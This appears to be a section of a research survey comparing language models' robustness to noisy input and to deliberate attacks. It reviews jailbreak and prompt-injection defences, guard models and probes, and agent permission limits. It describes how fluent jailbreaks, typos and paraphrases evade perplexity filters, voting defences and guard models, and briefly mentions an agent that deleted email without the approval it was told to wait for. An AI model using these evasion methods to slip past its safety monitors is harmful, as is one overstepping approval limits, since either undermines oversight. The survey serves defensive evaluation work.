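Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested whether a defence against attacks also helps with out-of-distribution input (text unlike a model's training data), and vice versa. In their attack defence, a model inspects a message for suspicious text, rewrites it, answers it and then checks the answer. In their method for out-of-distribution input, a model rewrites unfamiliar text to resemble familiar examples.

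They ran both methods on two collections of adversarial text, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, and on two unfamiliar subjects, product reviews and medical diagnosis. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no defence.

| Method and test | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Attack defence on PromptRobust | −19.1 | +5.3 |
| Attack defence on AdvGLUE++ | −7.2 | −1.2 |
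| Attack defence on product reviews | +4.8 | +4.0 |
| Attack defence on diagnosis | −1.5 | +6.6 |
| Rewriting on PromptRobust | +3.5 | −11.0 |
| Rewriting on AdvGLUE++ | −1.2 | +5.8 |
| Rewriting on product reviews | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| Rewriting on diagnosis | −5.0 | +4.0 |

Yang and colleagues report a negative correlation between the two kinds of robustness for LLaMA2-13B, a positive one for Mixtral and a neutral one for LLaMA2-7B. They acknowledge that the negative result depends heavily on one figure, a 19-point loss on PromptRobust. The attack defence made LLaMA2-13B worse at handling attacks and slightly better at product reviews.

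The correlations are weak evidence. Each is the slope of a line fitted to three or four methods per test, after rescaling so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. Mixtral's scores varied between methods by only 4 points on product reviews and by 23 on diagnosis, but the rescaling makes the two ranges equal. The neutral result for LLaMA2-7B may also depend on a misprint. One of its diagnosis scores appears as 60.0% accuracy with 16.0% recall, though the two figures are identical everywhere else in that set of results.

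Neither defence worked reliably on its own problem, so the study could not establish whether either one carries over. The new subjects also contained no deliberate typos or lost text, and the attacks were fixed texts not adapted to the defences. The study gives little reason to expect that making a larger model robust to noise will make it more or less vulnerable to attacks.

### Filtering out improbable text

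Early automated jailbreaks often added a string of gibberish to a forbidden request. A perplexity filter looks for such strings by measuring how badly a language model predicts the text. For a message of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

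Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any ordinary harmful request in their test set. On five open models, the filter caught virtually every attack that used a gibberish string. A second version checked the text in windows of ten tokens. When the attacker also optimised the string to look more natural, 17% to 32% of attacks passed this version, depending on the string's length.

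The filters also flagged harmless instructions: on average over the five models, the plain version flagged 6.3% and the windowed version 8.9% (range 2.5% to 16.2%). Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten harmless requests untenable, though they suggested that a company could send flagged messages for further checks instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says such filters have a low false-alarm rate because legitimate messages are rarely improbable. The measured rates don't support this, at least at the thresholds Jain and colleagues chose.

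Misspelled messages should trigger more false alarms from a perplexity filter. Suppose a message has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 20, so the perplexity is 20. A typo then splits one word into three fragments, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole message rises to about 42, and that of a ten-token window containing the fragments rises to about 105. The windowed filter is better at finding short attack strings, but it also reacts more strongly to a single typo.

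A limited search found no measurements of how often filters flag harmless messages with typos. Researchers could measure this for Polish-language filters with the test set from *PL-Guard* (2025), which includes a version with typos, scanning errors and other character changes. Of its 900 samples, 200 are safe. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also set off a perplexity filter, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

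That study also found that the filter worked very well on unreadable attack text and poorly on readable attacks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences with fluent, publicly available jailbreaks, and the perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 records. The filter detects unusual text, so it misses well-written attacks and may flag a hurried customer's message.

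### Rewriting the message

Jain and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each message before passing it on, hoping to remove the gibberish and keep the request. Attack success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack string. On Guanaco, another open model, it fell from 96% to 33%. It fell only from 96% to 88% on Alpaca, which already answered 95% of plain harmful requests, because paraphrasing can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse.

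Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing messages with GPT-3.5 lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10% to 15%. Part of the drop probably came from GPT-3.5 answering some messages instead of rewriting them. They also showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphrasing model could make it reproduce the attack string.

Paraphrasing is a plausible defence against both causes, because a model that rewrites a message will usually correct its spelling too. None of these studies tested it on misspelled harmless messages. In Brittlebench, paraphrases by GPT-4o barely changed most models' scores, but the original questions were clean. Paraphrasing can also lose detail. Yang and colleagues noticed that models often made sentences more neutral or positive when paraphrasing them, which affected later answers. Tone may be part of the information in a complaint or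 a description of symptoms.

A milder defence leaves the words unchanged but splits them into tokens at random. This cut attack success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But the added noise also weakened Vicuna's refusals, raising the share of plain harmful requests it answered from 6% to 11%, and its answers to harmless instructions got worse. Steger and colleagues got better results by training models on random splits, so the problem may be splits that the model wasn't trained on.

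### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. The method makes several copies of a prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are jailbroken. The user receives one of the answers that agrees with the vote. Gibberish attack strings tend to stop working when a few characters change. With more than six copies and random substitutions, attack success fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

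If each copy independently has a chance a of breaking the attack, the chance that a vote over N copies stops it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

If each altered copy has a probability a = 0.8 of stopping the attack, a vote among ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time. If a = 0.3, the vote stops it only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy, because voting amplifies whatever most of the copies do.

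Fluent attacks often survive a few changed letters, so *a* can be low. Robey and colleagues halved the success of a more natural-sounding attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, but Pratap and colleagues found that random character changes could make fluent jailbreaks succeed more often. Damaged text may reduce the model's tendency to refuse more than its ability to understand the request, which would also explain the result Jain and colleagues got when they split tokens at random.

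The defence requires N model runs per message and lowers accuracy somewhat. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on typo-free questions testing physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. If 10% of the words already contain typos, about 30% will be damaged in each copy. In Zhu and colleagues' maths tests, typos at that rate made the small models lose most of their score. The tasks and edits differ, but the comparison suggests that people who already type badly would lose the most accuracy from this defence.

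Two changes to the defence reduce the loss of performance on ordinary requests. The first uses the altered copies only for the vote and answers the original message if the vote detects no jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that this version matched the undefended model on a test of following instructions. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) makes the second change, replacing random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, because character changes can make ordinary requests incomprehensible.

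### False alarms from trained detectors

Many companies use an input detector trained on examples of attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven such detectors on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It still blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections.

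Adjusting the threshold did not solve this. None of the three detectors trained in the study could reach an F1 score of 0.95 while blocking at most 10% of these prompts, and their lowest average blocking rates were between 23% and 28%. Training on extra harmless prompts that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but many remained on the public ones. The detector learns the variations its developers thought of, which is also the weakness of training on noise.

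Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so ordinary customers would see far fewer false alarms. Another test uses harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that current detectors flagged between 0% and 10.6% of these prompts when they contained three such words. A rate of zero can be misleading, because a filter that rarely flags anything also achieves it. ShieldGemma, one of the detectors with no false alarms, classified only about 48% of replies correctly in a separate safety test.

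Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested guard models, which judge whether an assistant's reply is safe. They paraphrased replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of replies that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. Natural rewording therefore mostly put harmful replies at risk of passing, which is the kind of error an attacker wants.

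Training the guards to give every paraphrase the same verdict reduced reversals by 45% to 81%, depending on the model, and raised accuracy on average. The accuracy gain depended on the target score. When Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard towards the average score of the paraphrases, reversals often fell further but accuracy dropped, because the guards drifted towards rating everything safe. Anyone who chose a guard only for its stability under paraphrase would therefore pick a version that is easier to attack.

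Pinneri and Louizos report that their preferred method also works on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, but their results are more mixed. Reversals of confident "safe" verdicts in these styles rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for LLaMA Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos did not test whether the training made the guards harder to attack deliberately.

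### Typos that hide attacks from a detector

Noise can also make a defence against attacks fail. David and colleagues studied a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes a message. They trained it on 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets to recognise hostile messages, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message. The table shows the share of hostile messages the probe caught when they allowed it to flag 1% of harmless ones.

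| Version of the probe | Clean messages | Messages with typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on text with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Changed readout | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

For the changed readout, the system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and takes its reading at the end of that text. The reading then depends less on the exact spelling of the message. The added text hardly slows a single request.

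The errors tended to be missed attacks rather than false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and 175 are attacks, matching the share of jailbreaks in ToxicChat. If every message contained typos like these, the original probe would miss about 26 attacks instead of 5. Allowing a 5% false alarm rate would reduce the misses to about 6 but raise the number of harmless messages flagged from about 98 to 491.

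A team that tested its probe only on attacks without typos would miss this loss. Fixing it helps with both natural noise and crafted attacks, because attackers also make typos, by accident or on purpose. The repaired probe has not been shown to resist an attacker who searches for edits that fool it, because the researchers applied only fixed kinds of edits. The repair also may not carry over to other kinds of typos. A different probe lost only 0.3 points to the first set of typos but 16.8 to another set.

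Unfamiliar text impaired the probes more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without added typos. On the held-out datasets that contained both hostile and harmless messages, the original probe detected 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the changed readout raised this to 47.2%. The probe tests used only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

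### Why a noise test cannot predict resistance to attack

Attackers who design their input around a particular defence have defeated most published defences. Passing a noise test can't predict whether a new defence will withstand such attacks, because the tester, unlike the attacker, doesn't choose messages by studying the defence.

If an assistant handles 10,000 randomly misspelled messages without a failure, its true failure rate on such messages is probably below 0.03%. Even that rate could leave an attacker about 23,000 damaging versions of the 500-letter message with two letters changed. Under the half-space argument, fewer noise errors mean that the nearest failure is further away, but only for the kind of change tested, and an attacker can write a persuasive paragraph instead of using typos.

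One failed attack is limited evidence that a defence works. Robey and colleagues tried an attack adapted to their voting method and found it no stronger than the standard one. But they had optimised the adapted attack against an approximation of the defence, and it still relied on an unusual string of tokens. The fluent jailbreaks that later got past the defence came from public collections, and nobody had adapted them to any defence.

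### Limits on what the system can do

Other defences act after the model has answered. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes checking the output before displaying it or carrying it out as a strong basic defence if the system can recognise a harmful output. In the refund example, an ordinary program can look up the order, check that it belongs to the customer and compare the refund with the payment. These checks would stop a refund for order 4417 whether the customer had swapped two digits or was trying to steal, but they would not stop a customer who falsely reports that a real order never arrived.

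The argument for limits of this kind is based on how they work. To test them directly, researchers could run the same agent with and without each limit, on both misspelled and hostile requests, and count the harmful actions.

Permissions limit how much harm an agent can do by itself. In the invented shop, 40 successful attacks cost £500 each. If the payment system refused automatic refunds above £50 and each attacker got one refund, the monthly loss from attacks would fall from £20,000 to at most £2,000. The 200 failures caused by typos would still cost £1,000, because each was already below the cap. An attacker could still get £500 by making ten claims of £50, so the shop would also need a limit per account.

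Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent can do. If Summer Yue's agent had had permission only to read her email, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction to wait for approval. But read access can still expose private information if the agent can also send messages. Permissions also don't prevent bad advice, such as a medical chatbot telling someone with a dangerous headache to lie down in a dark room.

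**Confirmation** makes a person approve an action before it happens. Whether it helps depends on who that person is.

| Cause of the wrong payment | User confirms | Operator's staff confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The user mistypes the amount | Helps if the user reads the details | Helps if staff can tell what the user meant |
| A web page hides an instruction to pay someone | Helps if the user notices the unfamiliar payee | Helps if staff check where the request came from |
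| The user crafts a request to cheat the operator | Does not help, because the user wants the payment | Helps if staff check the claim |

The confirmation should show the actual payee and amount from the payment system. If the model writes the description, a misreading or an injected instruction can make that wrong too. People also stop reading when they have to approve too many requests. An attacker could lower a model's confidence, as in the tests on Jev, so that staff receive too many requests and are more likely to approve one carelessly.

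**Undo** includes a trash folder, a saved copy of a database and a delay before money leaves the account. It works for either cause if somebody notices the mistake in time. People are less likely to do so when noise caused the mistake, so undo is weaker against noise. In the invented shop, undo could repair at most the 24 typo failures and 36 successful attacks that somebody notices. In practice it would repair fewer of the attacks, because a thief will try to move the money before the delay ends. Undo can't make a password secret again after an agent has revealed it, or reverse a medical decision that a patient has already acted on.

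## Standards, surveys and cost estimates: how to weight the two

Limits on payments and account access reduce the harm a failure can do, but a company still has to decide how to divide its testing between messy messages and attacks. It could weight each cause by how often it occurs in use or by the worst damage it could do. It could also report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

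### Expected loss in one month

Frequency and damage both enter the expected loss, which is the average amount that failures cost over a period. For noise (n) and attacks (a) together,

$$L = N_n f_n c_n + N_a f_a c_a$$

N is the exposure, f is the increase in failure rate over clean, honest messages, and c is the average cost of each extra failure.

Suppose a support assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a month and 30% of them are noisy. Noise adds two percentage points to the failure rate, and each extra failure costs $2 in staff time. The 300,000 noisy messages therefore cause 6,000 extra failures, which cost $12,000. The assistant also receives 500 attacks, of which five (1%) succeed. The losses from noise and attacks are equal if each successful attack costs $12,000 ÷ 5 = $2,400.

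Whether an attack can do that much damage depends mainly on what the assistant can do. All the costs below are invented.

| What the assistant can do | Cost per noise failure | Monthly loss from noise | Cost per successful attack | Monthly loss from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | $2 | $12,000 | $100 | $500 |
| Send payments of up to $5,000 | $3 | $18,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
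| Read any customer's records | $3 | $18,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Noise costs more than attacks in the first row and less in the other two. The extra permissions make noise more expensive too. The $3 figure includes an assumed extra $100 of damage from one noise failure in 100, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer. The cost of an attack rises much more because the attacker chooses the payee and the amount.

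Agents make costly mistakes even without an attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service and excluded deliberate attacks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models.

The break-even cost of $2,400 is also sensitive to the other inputs. The 500 attacks are 0.05% of the messages. If attacks were 1.75% of messages, the share of jailbreaks in ToxicChat, 175 would succeed and the break-even cost would fall to about $69. If there were still 500 attacks but noise added only 0.2 points to the failure rate, the break-even cost would be $240. A company that hasn't measured its own traffic can't use the formula to find out which cause costs it more.

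### When a defence costs more than the attacks

A defence can also cause failures on ordinary messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when it is worth training a model to resist attacks if the training lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs.

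Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy the robust model loses. If all errors are equally harmful, the models break even when z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model can lose 0.95 percentage points, so it needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%.

If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equations give

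$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With k = 100, the robust model could lose almost 48 points and still break even, so the answer depends heavily on the cost ratio. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, if a bank approves a borrower by mistake, the borrower may still repay the loan, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

They nevertheless advise most companies against training robust models, because they think most businesses are unlikely to be attacked and other protections are cheaper. Their review of real cases left out manual attacks, such as the one on Microsoft's Tay. This omission makes the advice less useful for language models, which a person can attack by typing a sentence.

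The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose a filter stops all five monthly attacks on the support assistant, and each harmless message it blocks costs $2. If a successful attack costs $2,400, the filter breaks even when it blocks 6,000 harmless messages a month, or 0.6% of them. The plain perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions. At that rate, it would cost the company about $126,000 a month, so a successful attack would have to cost over $25,000 to justify the filter.

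### Weighting by frequency

A company that weights its tests by frequency will mostly test for the failures its customers meet most often, but it has to know what inputs its system receives. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally measure reliability against a known pattern of use, whereas an agent may receive any web page or instruction. An operator can partly solve this by sampling its own traffic.

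Sampling works much better for noise than for attacks. If a reviewer reads 3,000 random messages to the support assistant, about 900 will be noisy, which is enough to estimate how common noise is. The sample will contain only one or two attacks on average, and there is more than a one in five chance that it will contain none. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits because they give an upper limit on the attack rate, but that limit can be well above the true rate. Finding no attacks among 3,000 messages shows only that attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of the traffic, or fewer than 1,000 messages a month.

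A more serious objection is that attackers respond to weaknesses. Suppose someone posts a prompt that makes the support assistant misbehave half the time, and 2,000 people try it. Successful attacks rise from five a month to 1,000, although nobody has changed the assistant, and even at $100 each they cost $100,000. Jailbreak prompts do spread this way, as the WildChat logs show. By contrast, people do not misspell more words when an assistant handles misspellings badly, and some will probably type more carefully.

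New permissions can also attract attackers. Someone with a 1% chance of stealing $5,000 would gain an average of $50 per message, so an assistant that can send payments will probably receive more than 500 attacks. The table above uses 500 attacks in every row, so it probably understates the loss from attacks in its lower rows.

A clean record can be misleading even when attackers do nothing new. If a company has a 1 in 60 chance each month of a breach that costs $1,000,000, its expected loss from breaches is about $16,700 a month, more than the $12,000 from noise. But it has an 82% chance of having no breach in the first year. If it set its weights from the incidents in a year without a breach, it would probably give breaches no weight.

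### Weighting by the worst possible damage

A small company might survive years of $12,000 losses but go bankrupt after a single $1,000,000 breach. It therefore has good reason to spend more on preventing the breach than the expected loss alone would justify.

Industries where failures can kill people limit how often a failure may happen based on its severity. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. These rules account for both probability and severity by allowing minor failures to happen more often than severe ones.

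Limits on failure rates are hard to apply to a language model. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Even that result would apply only to inputs like the ones they tried.

If the company ignores probability and considers only the worst possible damage, any attack that might expose the whole customer database outweighs the 6,000 noise failures, however unlikely the attack is. The company would then test only for attacks and never find out that its assistant misreads common misspellings.

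In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call for cost-driven models of what an attacker might do. Their conference slides start from the premise that any attack will succeed given enough resources. If that is true, every system gets the same worst-case result with no limit on the attacker, so testers can compare two systems only by setting one, such as a maximum number of attempts, hours of work or amount of money spent.

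Some of the worst damage occurs without an attack. In Bean and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o told a participant with symptoms of a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room. A hospital that weights its tests by severity should therefore thoroughly test how the model handles incomplete descriptions of symptoms. OWASP's 75/25 mix of votes and incident data is a compromise between feared and recorded harm, but it does not estimate what failures cost.

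### Reporting the two separately

Averaging noise and attack results can make very different systems look the same. Suppose assistant A handles 98% of noisy messages without an extra failure and resists 99% of attacks, while assistant B handles 99.5% and resists 97.5%. Both average 98.5%. The table uses the same traffic and costs as the example above.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
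| Extra failures from noise | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Successful attacks, on average | 5 | 12.5 |
| Monthly loss if it only answers questions | $12,500 | $4,250 |
| Monthly loss if it can send payments | $43,000 | $67,000 |

B is better for answering questions and A for handling payments, but a buyer who saw only the average could not tell this.

HELM, a set of benchmarks that Stanford researchers published in 2022, was an early attempt to report several qualities of a language model together, including its accuracy and how well it handles small input changes such as typos. Rabanser and colleagues cite HELM as an inspiration and divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks and on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

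Their three robustness measures all use the same formula:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under original conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

The first measure used agent tools that failed with a probability of 20%. The second changed the names and formats that the tools used. The third used five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o.

Most models scored close to 1 on the first two measures but varied much more on paraphrases. When the instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading has less effect in the airline system because it allows only a few valid actions, while an agent on the open web can start an entirely different search. A company should therefore test paraphrases on its own tasks, since a good result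 on a restricted task may not carry over to an open one.

The paper's reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%, which an average would hide. That reason is sound, but the paper's separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits the most severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the mildest on 4%. The most severe violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the real costs can differ by a factor of thousands. The paper's charts avoid this problem by showing the number of violations at each level of severity.

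Averaging can also hide noise problems. If an agent loses 10% of its accuracy on paraphrases and scores perfectly on the other two robustness measures, its robustness score falls by about 0.033 and its overall reliability score by only 0.011.

Neither this study nor Brittlebench tests attacks, so a company would have to add an attack test. Separate results also don't determine how to divide a single budget. The company still has to estimate the cost of each kind of failure, but it can base those estimates on its own permissions and customers instead of accepting weights that a benchmark's designers chose.

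### The EU AI Act and NIST

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also separates the two causes. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include those that assess university applicants or people's creditworthiness, but an ordinary shop chatbot would usually fall outside the rule. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention typos, although a misspelled message seems to fit paragraph 4. It doesn't set a pass mark for either paragraph or rank one above the other.

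Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 intentional ones. They call the split artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act counts both as threats. Since a certificate under that law can serve as evidence that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, it is unclear which law's definition applies.

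Some language-model failures are hard to classify under this split. Nolte and colleagues consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, but a registered customer who jailbreaks a company's assistant is not obviously an unauthorised third party. An instruction that a criminal hides in a web page belongs under paragraph 5. The sample chat that misled Willison's retrieval system belongs under paragraph 4, because nobody meant any harm.

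Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This was partly because technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the only such standard published so far covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official method for testing robustness under the act.

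The EU AI Act already requires some developers to test their models against attacks. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists adversarial testing among the duties in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The chapter containing that article has applied since August 2025. For now, the act therefore puts more explicit pressure on developers of the most powerful models to test against attacks than on anyone to test against noise.

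*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into a list of checks and keeps a similar division. Its resilience checks include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately make parts of a system fail. It lists red teaming, in which testers attack the system, under a separate heading.

NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by when in a system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tester can use these categories to describe an attack precisely, but they don't include how often it happens or what it costs, so the taxonomy gives no basis for weighting attacks against natural noise.

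### What companies test

Security practitioners used to give attacks on machine learning a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed this to real attackers using simple methods that had little in common with the sophisticated attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector had been unsure about. According to their 2023 slides, the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades. They concluded that they could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats the point about missing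 evidence, but only for systems that detect network intrusions.

This history is weak evidence of how often people attack language models, because they can write a jailbreak or a prompt injection without computing gradients. But it does suggest that companies should start testing with prompts that are already circulating and with plain, persuasive requests, since attackers can try these with almost no effort.

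The surveys of companies are also old. Raff and colleagues cite one from 2020 in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building attack-resistant models. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what companies do now. A limited search found no recent survey that asked companies how they divide their testing between noise and attacks. OWASP's 2026 vote shows which risks practitioners worry about most, but not how much they test for each.

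Users seem to have different worries from security practitioners. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including false answers and the work of checking them. Noise is only one cause of unreliability, so the study is weak support for more noise testing. But it suggests that security practitioners' priorities are a poor substitute for customers' own.

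### What a test report should contain

Weighting the two causes by how often they occur requires tests built from real traffic. The company would sample its own messages, remove personal details, and count how many have typos, missing facts, stray pasted text or unusual layouts. For typos and layout, it can correct each message, run both versions several times and report the difference in failures. For missing facts, reviewers have to judge whether the assistant asked for them. Results by language and dialect would show whether the same groups of customers keep getting wrong answers.

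The most useful attack result for someone who weights by the worst damage is the success rate at several levels of effort, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A report of an attack should also state what the attackers knew about the system and whether they designed their attacks around its defences. The number of attempts is an incomplete measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time. If papers reported hours of work and money spent, a company could judge whether its system is worth attacking.

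Reporting the two separately requires both sets of results, with failures sorted by severity for each permission. For an assistant that can send payments, the report would give how many noisy trials and how many attack trials ended in a wrong payment, along with the amounts. It would give the same counts for exposed records and for wrong answers. If the company later raises the payment limit from $50 to $5,000, it can keep its counts of how often the assistant misreads a message, but it needs new cost figures. It also needs a new attack test, because the higher limit gives attackers a reason to try harder.
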